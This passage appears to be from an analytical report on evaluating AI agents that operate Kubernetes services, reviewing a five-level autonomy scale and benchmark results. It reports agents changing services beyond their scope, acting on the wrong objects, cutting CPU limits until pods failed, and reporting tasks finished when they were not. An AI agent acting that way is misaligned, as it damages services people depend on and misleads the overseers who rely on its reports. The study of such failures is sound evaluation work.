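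An agent may also be good at diagnosing problems but bad at detecting them. Detection in these tests often meant comparing a measurement with a limit, and the model got the comparison wrong four times. A model with this weakness might still reason well about logs once a conventional alert had pointed it to the right service. The tests wouldn't show whether it could, because they score a diagnosis only after the agent has detected the problem. Catalogue had a real problem in 18 of the lone agent's checks. The agent missed the problem in six of those checks, and these misses don't count against it at maintenance Level 4.

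The results still give the order some support. Average success fell from detection to diagnosis to repair, as one would expect if each stage were harder than the last. But the order could change with the fault. For example, a crashed pod is easy to restart, even though the crash may be hard to explain. The usual order holds for a missing database index, which is easy to explain but takes some care to add to a busy database without slowing the shop.

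The scoring of maintenance Level 5 makes the problem worse because any method that removes the symptoms is accepted. A restart leaves the leak in place, but it gets the same score as a rollback if Catalogue is healthy at the final check. A check two minutes after the repair would probably not show the difference.

In a 2021 interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, the chair of the J3016 committee called the driving levels a convention that could have been different but was at least "comprehensive and internally coherent". The maintenance scale is also a convention, but it is not as coherent. Its levels are numbered as a single sequence, although the lower ones rank tasks by difficulty and the upper ones list the stages of an incident.

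One hypothetical agent notices 95 of 100 problems, finds the cause of 30 and fixes 80, mostly with restarts. Another notices only 40, but when an engineer points it to a problem, it finds the cause nine times out of ten and usually fixes it. If an agent must pass every level below the one it claims, the first is at maintenance Level 3 and the second at maintenance Level 2. These ratings also depend on the pass mark, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify.

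A company with no night shift might reasonably choose the first agent, if someone investigates the restarts in the morning. A company that already has good alerts and an engineer on call would do better with the second, despite its lower level.

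## What separates an imperative task from a declarative one?

An imperative task specifies an action for the agent to carry out, while a declarative task specifies a result to achieve. "Scale Catalogue to three replicas" is imperative, and it succeeds if the agent carries out that action. "Keep Catalogue's P99 latency under 200 milliseconds" is declarative, and it succeeds if the condition holds, whatever the agent did to bring that about. In Zhang and colleagues' scale, maintenance Levels 1 and 2 cover imperative tasks and the three higher levels cover declarative ones.

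### A test for each kind of task

The two requests lead to different tests on Catalogue:

- **Imperative:** does Catalogue have three replicas now that the agent has finished?
- **Declarative:** was Catalogue's P99 latency under 200 milliseconds in every five-minute window from Monday to Sunday?

The imperative test takes a few seconds. The declarative one takes a week and 2,016 measurements.

Both tests check the state of the service, because most commands visibly change it. Asking what the agent should do if everything is already fine helps tell the tasks apart. An engineer who orders a restart of Catalogue wants a restart even if every pod is healthy, but an agent with a latency goal should leave a fast service alone. By this standard, "scale to three" is borderline, because an agent that finds three replicas already running has nothing to do.

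A declarative test also needs an exact period and measurement method. "P99 latency under 200 milliseconds throughout the week" could mean the P99 of all the week's requests taken together, which is a much weaker requirement than the one above. With steady traffic, one hour contains about 0.6% of the week's requests, so every request in that hour could take three seconds and the weekly P99 could still be under 200 milliseconds.

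### How Kubernetes keeps a declared state

Kubernetes has always been largely declarative. Catalogue's configuration file, called a manifest, describes the desired state of the service, for example with the line `replicas: 3`. Kubernetes stores this description as the "spec" and records what is actually running as the "status". The Kubernetes documentation calls the stored object a "record of intent".

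Programs called controllers then compare the two in an endless loop and act on any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers*, a page of the same documentation, compares them to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off to bring a room to the set temperature. If one of Catalogue's three pods fails, the status drops to two and a controller starts a replacement. A busy cluster (the group of machines that Kubernetes manages) may never reach a stable state, which doesn't matter as long as the controllers can keep making useful corrections.

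The same request can be imperative for the agent and declarative for Kubernetes. When the agent is told to scale Catalogue to three replicas, it changes the number in the spec, checks the result and stops. Kubernetes then keeps three replicas running until someone sets a different number. The agent's work takes a few minutes, but its effect may last for months, even if the number was badly chosen.

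A direct command bypasses the team's review process and leaves no record of the earlier configuration. If the agent adds a third replica to Catalogue this way while the team's manifest file still specifies two, the third disappears when an engineer later replaces the live configuration with that file. The agent could edit the file instead, so that colleagues can review the change first. The Kubernetes documentation warns against using both methods on the same object.

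### What an agent adds to a controller

A controller needs someone to choose the desired state. For some goals, ordinary software can do even that. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes a controller that checks a metric every 15 seconds by default and sets the number of replicas with a short formula:

new replicas = current replicas × (current value ÷ target value), rounded up

Suppose Catalogue's three replicas are using 90% of the CPU they requested and the target is 60%. The formula gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so the autoscaler runs five. It ignores differences from the target of less than about 10%. When the load falls, it uses the highest number it has calculated in the past five minutes, so that it doesn't add and remove replicas with every fluctuation.

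Engineers can also give the autoscaler a latency target, but the formula works only if extra replicas reduce latency. Suppose catalogue-db is the bottleneck and latency is 400 milliseconds against a target of 200. The autoscaler doubles the replicas from three to six. Latency doesn't change, so the autoscaler goes to 12 and keeps adding replicas until it reaches the maximum the engineers have set.

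An agent could read a trace, find that the time goes into database calls, and choose a different state, such as the previous release or more CPU for the database. The agent works out which state would meet the goal, and controllers can maintain that state once the agent has submitted it. The maintenance Level 2 task of setting up automatic scaling depends on this division of work. The agent picks the thresholds, and the autoscaler can then run without it.

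The agent can also get the translation wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave their manager agent the goal of bringing the combined P99 latency of Catalogue and the front end under 400 milliseconds. In one run, the manager measured about 700 milliseconds for Catalogue and 400 for the front end, and set each service's agent a target of less than 200. In another, it set each target at less than 400, which would have allowed a total of almost 800. That run still passed, so the two agents must have done better than their targets required.

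### Are the maintenance Level 2 tasks imperative?

Zhang and colleagues apply the two words to nearly identical requests. Their introduction gives an end-to-end response time under 200 milliseconds as an example of a declarative task. Yet they describe maintenance Levels 1 and 2 as imperative, and one of their Level 2 tasks is to reduce Catalogue's P99 latency to under 300 milliseconds.

The contradiction mostly goes away if one asks separately who starts the task, who chooses the steps and how long the result must hold.

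| Task on Catalogue | Who starts it? | Who chooses the steps? | How long must the result hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale to three replicas | Engineer | Engineer | Until the agent has checked it |
| Reduce P99 latency to under 300 ms | Engineer | Agent | Until the agent has checked it |
| Check Catalogue's health and repair it if necessary | Researchers, in the tests | Agent, within a written outline | Until the agent has checked it |
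| Keep P99 latency under 200 ms all week | Agent or a monitoring program | Agent | All week |

The 300-millisecond task is imperative in that a person starts it and it ends after one success, but declarative in that the agent has to find the method. Both of the paper's descriptions are defensible, but they refer to different columns of the table.

The test task for maintenance Levels 3 to 5, shown in the third row, is a problem for the scale. Zhang and colleagues call these levels declarative, but the researchers started each check, and the task did not require Catalogue to stay healthy afterwards.

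Duration also affects how a company has to set up the agent. An agent whose loop ends when the goal is met can't keep Catalogue fast all week by itself. A timer, an alert or something similar has to restart it, and the weekly goal then depends on that ordinary software as much as on the language model. A company that buys an agent because it "accepts goals" should check whether that means the second row of the table or the fourth.

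### The CPU-reduction failure

For another maintenance Level 2 goal, Zhang and colleagues told the Catalogue agent to bring the service's average CPU use below 30% of its limit while 50 simulated users kept the shop moderately busy. The agent succeeded in two of three runs. In the other run, it reduced Catalogue's CPU request and limit, and the pods stopped working.

Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains what these two settings do. The request is the amount of CPU that Kubernetes reserves for a container when choosing a machine to run it on. If several containers compete for a busy processor, those with larger requests get more time. The limit is the most CPU a container can use, and a container that reaches it has to wait before it can run again.

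Cutting the limit therefore tends to raise the percentage. Suppose Catalogue has one pod, which uses a tenth of a processor core and has a limit of two tenths, so it is at 50%. A second replica would share the work and bring each pod down to about 25%. Doubling the limit would also bring the figure down to 25%. Halving the limit would put the pod at 100%, with no spare capacity if traffic rose.

The agent probably confused using less CPU with having less CPU available. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the pods stopped working altogether. Heavy CPU use alone wouldn't do this, because Kubernetes slows such containers down rather than stopping them. Perhaps Catalogue became so slow that it failed its health probes and Kubernetes kept restarting it.

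The request included a number but omitted the most important condition, that Catalogue had to keep serving customers. Few engineers would think to write that down. A pod that isn't running uses no CPU, so a monitor that checked only CPU usage might have recorded a success. The researchers could mark this run as a failure because they graded the runs by reading the agents' logs.

The mistake recurred when the manager agent was in charge. Five of its six CPU-reduction runs failed. In two of them, the Catalogue agent took a wrong action and reported that it had finished, and the manager accepted the report and closed the task. In another, the agents for Catalogue and the front end cut their CPU requests in the same round.

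### What a goal leaves unstated

An engineer who asks for lower latency assumes that the agent won't turn customers away, delete their orders, multiply the hosting bill or damage another service. A command also leaves these conditions unstated, but they matter less because the command specifies most of what will change. An agent given a goal has to search for a method, and the engineer would have forbidden some of the methods it can find. For example, the Catalogue agent failed only one latency run when working alone, and in that run it had edited the configuration of a different service.

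Many of these conditions can be written down. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a set of repair tasks on realistic business applications, checks each repair in two ways. The "outcome gate" sends fresh traffic after the agent has stopped and measures latency, errors and the share of requests that succeed. It runs for only three minutes, so it doesn't show whether the service would stay healthy for a week. The "safety gate" covers what a goal usually leaves out. It restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data alone. A repair that emptied a queue of waiting work or switched off traffic would fail, even if latency were excellent.

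Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what agents do when a harmless instruction leaves something out. They built 69 routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a development service or silencing an alert. For each task they wrote one fully explicit instruction and 31 variants of it, for a total of 2,208 instructions. The variants differed in how clearly the user stated the action, how exactly the user identified the object, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared production system. A vague instruction might refer to "the old one" when several objects matched. The system, the tools and the correct action stayed the same, so only the wording could explain differences in behavior.

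The researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. All three ran in OpenCode, a program that gives a model access to files and commands. Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, which made five combinations of model and program. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without asking for confirmation.

Ordinary software then compared the system before and after each run to check for two kinds of violation. In a **wrong target** violation, the agent changed an object other than the intended one. In an **over-scope** violation, it did something broader or more destructive than necessary, even if it acted on the right object.

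In runs where the agents acted, they committed at least one violation 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract omits this condition, and Fu and colleagues repeat the figure as if it were a share of all runs. Across all runs, including those in which the agents asked a question or stopped without changing anything, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, which is still high for instructions with no malicious intent.

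Naming the exact object helped most. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only the intended change, excluding runs in which the agents took no action.

| What varied in the instruction | Clearest or most contained version | Vaguest or most far-reaching version |
|---|---|---|
| The object | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| The action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| The possible damage | 42.4% | 43.0% |

The bottom row is the worrying one because the agents acted in 64.0% of runs when the possible damage was not contained, barely less than the 65.5% when it was. A careful engineer slows down on hearing that a change will affect production, but mentioning production in the instruction did very little to stop the agents from acting.

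Some combinations of model and surrounding program asked the user for clarification much more often than others. Haiku asked in 38% to 45% of its runs, and DeepSeek-v4 in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from whether the program gives the model a ready-made way to ask a question, though they didn't test this separately.

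Work on running services produced the most overreach. Over-scope violations occurred in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks. No other category exceeded 37.6%. Ji and colleagues explain that these tasks go through shared mechanisms, such as the rules that route traffic, so a change meant for one service can easily affect others. They treat the infrastructure figure as a trend because it is based on few tasks.

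Two of the three models are small and cheap, and their makers' larger models may well be more careful. The agents also lacked much of the context that a real operator would use to work out what "the old one" means. Most of the vague instructions were incomplete commands, so they are only indirect evidence about goals. "Reduce Catalogue's CPU use" specifies the object but not the action, and the agents handled a missing action better than a missing object. "Make the shop faster" specifies neither, so it would probably be more dangerous.

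### When a goal is safer than a command

Exact commands can also do damage. Even when the instruction named the exact object, agents in the study by Ji and colleagues exceeded the necessary scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, although some of those instructions were vague about the action. People also make such mistakes. One of the incidents behind the test tasks is GitLab's 2017 deletion of its production database, which involved the wrong database directory.

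A command also commits the agent to the engineer's diagnosis. If the engineer orders three replicas when the cause is a memory leak, the agent is finished once the third replica is running. An agent with a latency goal would have a reason to measure again, see that the improvement didn't last and try something else. This freedom is most useful at night, when nobody is awake to correct the order.

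How well an agent handles a declarative task depends on the goal. Across all the maintenance Level 2 runs, with and without the manager, Zhang and colleagues' agents met their latency targets eight times out of nine but their CPU targets only three times out of nine. The sample is small and covers one model, GPT-4 Turbo. Latency is close to what customers care about, while a low CPU percentage is a stand-in, usually for spare capacity or a smaller bill. An agent that pursues a stand-in has more ways to reach the number while harming the service.

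Latency can also mislead an agent, because a service that instantly returns an error page to everyone has very low latency. A more careful version of the week-long goal might read: keep Catalogue's P99 latency under 200 milliseconds in every five-minute window, with at least 99.9% of requests answered correctly and no more than six replicas, and don't change any other service or any stored data.

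Kubernetes can reject any configuration in which a container requests less CPU than a set minimum, so the engineer doesn't have to rely on the agent to respect every clause. With a sensible minimum, Kubernetes would have rejected a drastic cut before it reached Catalogue's pods, even if the agent had still misunderstood the CPU task.

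## How was the five-level scale first tested, and what did the results show?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the scale in 2024 with agents built on GPT-4 Turbo, and concluded that their system had reached maintenance Level 3. Much stronger models are available now, so the scores are a starting point for comparison but weak evidence of what agents can do today. The conclusion also depends on a few dozen checks of one small web shop. The paper's appendix lists each check that went into the averages.

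### One agent per service, and a manager

Each service in the system has its own agent, made up of a planner and an executor. The planner is a language model that breaks a task into steps and writes one command or short program at a time. The executor is ordinary software that runs each one.

The service agents report to the group manager, which also runs on GPT-4 Turbo and splits goals for the whole shop into sub-tasks. Its instructions forbid it to change any service itself, so it can only assign work and read reports.

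The manager and the agents communicate through message queues, which hold each message until the recipient is ready for it. The manager puts a sub-task in the Catalogue agent's queue. When the agent has finished, it puts a response in the manager's queue, or an "issue" if it couldn't solve the problem. The manager then closes the task or sends out revised sub-tasks. Each exchange is called a round, and a typical goal takes about three. The agents collect measurements in the first round and act on them in the second, and the manager sums up in the third.

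The manager therefore has only the information that the agents send it. Each agent has to call a function named `report_result` when it finishes, and if it doesn't, the manager never receives the outcome.

### The live test

Zhang and colleagues ran Sock Shop on a small Kubernetes cluster with six processor cores and 16 GB of memory, and sent it traffic from 20 to 100 simulated users. On a live service, the agent's actions change what it measures next, and a bad repair does visible damage. Researchers often test models on a fixed set of recorded data instead, which is easier to repeat but doesn't show these effects.

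The researchers tested maintenance Levels 1 and 2 with 16 tasks, 12 for the Catalogue agent and four for the manager, and ran each task three times.

The researchers tested maintenance Levels 3 to 5 with a single combined task. The agent had to check the service against the three service-level objectives (SLOs) and, if it found a violation, diagnose the problem, repair it and confirm the recovery. Before sending the task, they injected one of the three problems: a broken image in Catalogue's pod (pod failure), a fully occupied CPU (CPU stress), or traffic that rose gradually to 100 simulated users.

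The test repeated each of three problems three times, giving nine runs for the Catalogue agent working alone and nine for the manager with its agents for Catalogue and the front end. In each run, the lone agent checked the service three times in a row in case it missed the problem at first, for a total of 27 checks. The manager received the task once and could use any number of rounds.

Two of the paper's authors, both experienced with Kubernetes, graded the runs by reading the agents' chat logs independently.

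| Maintenance Level | Lone Catalogue agent | Manager and its agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, simple instructions | 21 of 21 (1.0) | Not tested |
| 2, planned tasks | 13 of 15 (0.87) | 7 of 12 (0.58) |
| 3, detection | 20 of 27 (0.74) | 9 of 10 (0.90) |
| 4, diagnosis | 6 of 12 (0.50) | 4 of 8 (0.50) |
| 5, repair | 3 of 12 (0.25) | 8 of 19 (0.42) |

The lone agent was very reliable at simple instructions. It needed about five steps for a maintenance Level 1 task and eight for a maintenance Level 2 task, where a step is one call to the language model. The change itself often took only one or two steps, and the agent used the rest to check the service before and after. Across these 36 runs, it wrote only four commands that failed to execute, and it usually corrected them itself.

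Coordination took many steps. The manager and its agents used about 31 steps for a maintenance Level 2 task and 45 for an injected problem, while the lone agent used about nine for each of its checks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sending a request straight to the right agent may sometimes be more efficient.

The manager resolved the injected problem in six of nine runs. The lone agent had resolved it in two of eight runs at the first check and in three by the third. Its ninth run doesn't count because the injection failed. The researchers suggest that the hierarchy may improve the success rate, but the difference between six of nine and three of eight could easily be luck.

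### What the detection score counts

The lone agent's detection score of 0.74 reflects how well it both notices real problems and recognizes a healthy service. The appendix lets readers separate the two.

| Injected problem | Real problems noticed | Healthy checks judged correctly | Correct diagnoses | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pod failure | 5 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| CPU stress | 6 of 9 | No healthy checks | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
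| Rising traffic | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 12 of 18 | 8 of 9 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

The GPT-4 Turbo agent noticed two-thirds of the real problems. Its overall score of 0.74 (20 out of 27) is less impressive than it looks, because an agent that raised the alarm at every check would have scored 18, despite being wrong all nine times the service was healthy.

The number of checks made while a service was healthy was also left to chance. Some came after a successful repair, and others when the traffic wasn't causing a violation. In the run with the failed injection, Catalogue stayed healthy throughout, and the agent earned three correct verdicts. A different mix of healthy and unhealthy checks would have given the same agent a different score. In ordinary operation, when services are healthy at nearly every check, an agent that never reported a problem would score close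 to 100%.

The one false alarm came after a successful repair, when the agent ran a faulty command and took its output as a sign of trouble. One false alarm in nine checks would be too high a rate for a real service. At that rate, an agent that checked Catalogue every five minutes would raise 32 false alarms a day and would be instructed to take corrective action each time. Nine checks are far too few to estimate the true rate, which anyone considering such an agent would need to know.

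How well the agent detected problems depended heavily on the kind of problem. It noticed the broken image every time, which is the easiest case because Kubernetes shows that the pod isn't ready. It noticed rising traffic in only one of four checks. Across CPU stress and rising traffic, it missed six times, four because it compared numbers wrongly and two because it skipped part of the task. A company could have avoided the four wrong comparisons by using a simple alert rule, which doesn't make that kind of arithmetic mistake.

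The agent repaired 3 of the 12 problems counted in its repair score, which excludes problems it missed. Including those, it repaired 3 of 18, or one in six, which is the relevant figure for a company with nobody on call.

One of the pod-failure runs suggests that the diagnosis score is also too high. At the first check, the agent misunderstood a message in the description of Catalogue's deployment, and its repair accidentally removed the injected fault and introduced a new one. At the next two checks, it correctly identified the cause but couldn't restore the right setting. So two of its six correct diagnoses were apparently of a problem it had caused itself.

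### Why some repairs worked without a diagnosis

The manager and its agents resolved all six cases of pod failure and CPU stress, four of them without a correct diagnosis. The way the researchers injected the faults probably explains much of this.

According to *implement chaos engineering in k8s*, a page from the makers of the fault-injection tool Chaos Mesh, a pod failure replaces the image in the running pod with a placeholder named "pause". The tool doesn't change Catalogue's deployment, which should still list the correct image. Almost any action that made Kubernetes create a new pod could then have fixed the fault, even if the agent had a mistaken theory about the logs. This would also explain the lone agent's accidental repair.

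Chaos Mesh's *Simulate Stress Scenarios* explains that the CPU stress comes from a program inside the chosen container. The lone agent usually responded by adding replicas, which gave Catalogue more pods but left the overloaded container as it was. In one run it tried this at all three checks. The graders noted five times that it had not looked at the CPU limit, which it needed in order to understand the problem.

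The manager's agents more often raised the CPU allocation, which can satisfy the SLO by lowering the percentage in use. Changing the allocation in a deployment also normally makes Kubernetes replace the pods, which may have removed the stress program along with the old container. Either way, the service could pass without any agent finding out that a stray program had been using the CPU. On a real service, whatever started that program might start it again.

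Rising traffic had no such shortcut. Both Catalogue and the front end were overloaded, so both needed enough capacity, and all three runs failed:

- In the first run, the Catalogue agent requested more CPU than the limit allowed, so the change failed. On its second attempt it succeeded, but it misread the numbers and believed that it hadn't. Meanwhile, the front-end agent raised its CPU limit but lowered its memory limit, which made the repair fail. The manager gave up after 66 steps.
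- In the second run, the manager got the CPU limit wrong and ended the task before anyone had attempted a repair.
- In the third run, the agents correctly diagnosed both services. The Catalogue agent then did nothing, and the front-end agent fixed its service but forgot to report it. The manager was left waiting for a reply.

The manager's repair score counts a successful repair as a failure if its report was missing or wrong. Counting the three such repairs as successes would raise the score from 8 to 11 out of 19. There is a good reason to exclude them, since a manager that doesn't know about a repair may order another one, but the repairs did restore the service for customers.

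### What went wrong most often

Zhang and colleagues sorted the failures of the lone agent and the manager's team by cause. The last row also includes the manager's mistakes on maintenance Level 2 tasks.

| Part of the work | Failures | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 | Wrong comparison of numbers (4), skipped task (3), misleading output from an earlier action (1) |
| Diagnosis | 10 | Missing information, such as the CPU limit (5), misleading output (3), skipped task (2) |
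| Repair | 18 | Ineffective action (4), action too weak (4), wrong or missing report (4), wrong action (3), change never applied (3) |
| Manager's assignments | 14 | Skipped task (7), incorrect report from an agent (5), wrong conclusion from a report (2) |

The run-by-run results contain 20 failed repairs, two more than this summary, so the exact counts for repair are slightly uncertain.

Many of these failures have little to do with understanding distributed systems. Skipped tasks account for 12 of the 50, and wrong or missing reports for another nine. The researchers propose a stronger model, or additions such as a second agent that criticizes the first. Those might well help, but some of the problems have simpler solutions. For example, ordinary software could keep a task open until it had measured the service itself, so the manager wouldn't have to trust an agent's claim of success.

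The failures in diagnosis are harder to fix. An agent that sees high CPU use will look up the CPU limit only if it recognizes that the limit is relevant. A programmer could instruct it to check the limit, but adding an instruction for every such fact would bring back the weakness of rule-based systems.

### Did the system reach maintenance Level 3?

Zhang and colleagues set no pass mark, but they treat 0.74 for detection as enough and 0.50 for diagnosis as too little, so the implied pass mark lies somewhere in between. If an agent also has to pass every lower level, the result changes with the mark:

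| Pass mark | Lone agent | Manager and its agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Maintenance Level 4 | Maintenance Level 4 |
| 70% | Maintenance Level 3 | Fails maintenance Level 2 |
| 80% | Maintenance Level 2 | Fails maintenance Level 2 |
| 90% | Maintenance Level 1 | Fails maintenance Level 2 |

The manager's results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion. The researchers cite its detection score of 0.90 as further support for maintenance Level 3, but it scored only 0.58 on maintenance Level 2 tasks, mainly because of the CPU-reduction failures. The 0.90 also covers only five of its nine runs, because the other four produced no detection verdict to grade.

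None of the 70%, 80% and 90% marks is obviously right. A detection rate of 74% might be useful as a supplement to conventional alerts, but it would be far too low for an agent that was a payment service's only monitor. The paper's abstract reports significant progress toward maintenance Level 3, while its conclusion says that the system achieves it.

Even with an agreed mark, the sample is too small to show whether the agent passed. The usual textbook margin of error works badly on small samples, and *Position*-style warnings aside, the arithmetic is easy to get wrong in the agent's favor: as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out, the margin shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right, which falsely suggests certainty. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a success rate p in n independent trials, it runs between

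(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For detection, p is 20/27 and n is 27, which gives a range of about 55% to 87%. The true rate could therefore be little better than a coin toss or good enough for many purposes. For repair, 3 of 12 gives about 9% to 53%. Even the perfect score at maintenance Level 1 is compatible with a true success rate of 85%.

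These ranges are still too narrow because the checks weren't independent. Each run contributed three checks of the same deployment, often with the same problem, and an agent that misunderstood it once was likely to do so again. In the experiments in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), where language models played games, intervals that allowed for related trials were typically about four times as wide, though that factor can't be applied to Sock Shop. Using only the first check of each run avoids most of this dependence. The agent judged seven of those nine checks correctly, for a range of about 45% to 94%.

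The instructions also helped the agent. The researchers told it to check the SLOs, specified the label that identifies Catalogue's pods, named the metrics to use, and supplied working queries for the request rate and P99 latency. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these hints make the system less general, but consider them necessary because a language model lacks information about how a particular company has set up its monitoring.

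Several of the same researchers later tested whether agents could find such details themselves. In *Enabling Autonomic Microservice Management through Self-Learning Agents*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the Sock Shop hints and had a second model set exploration tasks, starting with easy ones such as finding Catalogue's version. The agents saved what worked in a library of skills. Each of the three trials had five rounds of three tasks, took less than 30 minutes and cost under $10.

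The agents learned the kubectl commands first. In two of the three trials they then had trouble with Prometheus, especially with latency queries, which an agent needs to check the latency SLO. In one trial, Yu and colleagues also gave the agents operational tasks from the 2024 test after each round, and success rose as the agents learned more about the shop. This suggests that the original hints contributed to the high scores on routine work. However, GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4 Turbo by then, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. If an agent can replace many of the hints in half an hour, the result also suggests that needing them is a fairly minor obstacle. The follow-up didn't repeat the tests with injected faults, so it doesn't show how much the hints helped with detection.

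The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's. Given a definition of "healthy" and instructions for querying Sock Shop, GPT-4 Turbo reliably carried out simple commands and noticed about two-thirds of the problems. In a few cases it detected a problem and fixed it without a person telling it what was wrong. This was a real advance over rule-based systems, but GPT-4 Turbo still did not perform well enough to manage Catalogue without supervision.

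Zhang and colleagues recommend further tests on other systems, including ones that aren't built from microservices. They designed the message queues so that service agents could work out problems among themselves, but none of their tasks tested whether the agents could do this without a manager.

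## How often can current agents diagnose and repair a single failure?

In tests published between May and October 2026, the best agent in each test repaired between 18% and 100% of the failures. Part of this spread comes from some tests using newer models, and much of the rest comes from some tests checking repairs more strictly. None of the tests measures detection, because every problem contains a real fault for the agent to deal with. The scores therefore apply only to maintenance Levels 4 and 5.

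### Grading a diagnosis

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) The systems include a social network and a hotel booking site, both demonstration programs like Sock Shop. An agent can read metrics, logs and traces and run any kubectl command. It has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and then report that it has finished the repair.

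The faults are real defects, such as a wrong network port, that stay in place until somebody corrects them. This fixes a flaw in the 2024 tests, where almost any action that replaced a pod could remove the injected fault. The researchers also added noise to half the runs. Every five minutes, they introduced two unrelated disturbances, such as a crashing pod or dropped packets, that went away by themselves after two minutes.

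A language model grades each diagnosis by comparing it with a description of the injected fault and answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about location (whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault began rather than one affected by it), three are about the nature of the fault, including details such as the wrong port number, and three are about its scope. A diagnosis needs at least seven of the nine points to pass. For Catalogue's memory leak, a diagnosis that named Catalogue and described the slow pages but blamed the network would score at most six and fail.

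A human expert independently graded 100 of the diagnoses and agreed with the grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 95. This reduces the concern that the model favored its own answers, since it also powered two of the four agents in the test.

After the agent attempts a repair, ordinary software checks that the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, for example by measuring how many user requests succeed.

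Clark and colleagues ran each agent three times on every problem, with and without noise. Claude Code and Codex are general programming agents, while Stratus is specialized for diagnosing and repairing service failures. Each cell shows the result without noise, followed by the result with noise.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6%, 62.6% | 75.6%, 76.3% | 60.7%, 53.7% |
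| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 70.0%, 59.3% | 63.7%, 61.9% | 53.3%, 45.9% |
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5%, 51.5% | 78.5%, 61.1% | 54.8%, 39.6% |
| Stratus with Kimi K2.5 | 40.4%, 38.1% | 40.4%, 41.9% | 27.4%, 26.7% |

Diagnosis success ranged from 38.1% to 72.6%, and repair success from 40.4% to 78.5%. The model mattered more than the program around it, at least for Stratus, which succeeded half as often in runs without noise when Kimi K2.5 replaced Sonnet.

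Noise from passing disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis. The agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, which was sometimes one of these disturbances. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was already investigating.

### Failures below the application

Clark and colleagues took 34 of the 90 problems from older benchmarks and wrote 43 similar ones. The other 13 are new kinds of failure, including disk errors, and the agents did much worse on these. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet correctly diagnosed and repaired the failure in 63.7% of runs on the older problems but 17.9% on the new kinds. Claude Code's rate fell from 60.8% to 28.2%, and Codex's from 57.8% to 15.4%. The paper's abstract describes these gaps as "up to 40%", though the largest is nearly 46 percentage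 points.

The exact size of the drop is uncertain. Claude Code solved 48.7% of its runs on the new kinds of failure with noise, far more than without it, yet random disturbances seem unlikely to make a disk error easier to diagnose. With only thirteen problems and three runs of each, luck could have affected the results a lot. Still, every agent did worse on the new kinds than on the old ones, both with and without noise.

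In one of the new problems, a disk occasionally returns errors when a program reads a file, and the databases on that machine crash with the message "input/output error". No run by Stratus or Claude Code scored more than two out of nine points for its diagnosis. The agents blamed the application's error handling, and none suggested checking the disk, as an experienced engineer might well do after reading that message.

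The metastable failures, in which an overload outlives its trigger, were difficult for a different reason. In one problem, the parts of the hotel booking site give up on a call after 50 milliseconds and retry it as many as 30 times. The site is busy, with 3,000 requests a second, but it copes. Then a short burst of CPU stress slows it down, the calls time out, and the retries keep the site overloaded after the burst has ended. (The front end's repeated requests to Catalogue could do the same to Sock Shop.)

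In these problems, a bad setting in the application combines with a CPU or memory limit that leaves the system no spare capacity. The agents usually found the bad setting, which shows up in traces, but almost never found the limit, because it produces no error message. No agent worked out how the two interacted. Codex found the limit once, but then dismissed the application setting as a side effect.

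Some agents repaired the system anyway by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the backlog of repeated requests. Others got the diagnosis badly wrong. In one problem, the real fault was a setting that made programs reclaim memory too often. One agent saw an unexplained 300-millisecond gap in its traces, concluded that somebody had added a 150-millisecond network delay in each direction, and proposed removing a network rule that did not exist.

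### From diagnosis to repair

Agents still skip maintenance Level 4, as they did in 2024. After a wrong diagnosis, the agents in SREGym repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise. Sometimes they recognized a symptom and applied the usual remedy without identifying the cause. In other runs they found that the failure persisted, dropped their first diagnosis and tried again. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

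A correct diagnosis helped a great deal, but 11% to 32% of the repairs that followed one still failed.

In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied this last step separately. They recorded 302 incidents on Online Boutique, another demonstration shop, covering eight types of fault in six services. A model reads the recorded evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes one action and its target. The seven possible actions include restarting a service, adding replicas and raising a memory limit.

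The action has to match the fault. In one incident, the cart service has a fault in DNS, which translates service names into network addresses. Restarting a service doesn't fix that fault, so the only valid action is to repair the name lookup.

The researchers tested five language models with and without retrieval, which adds relevant text to the model's input. With retrieval, the results were:

| Model family | Named the right service | Proposed a valid action |
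|---|---|---|
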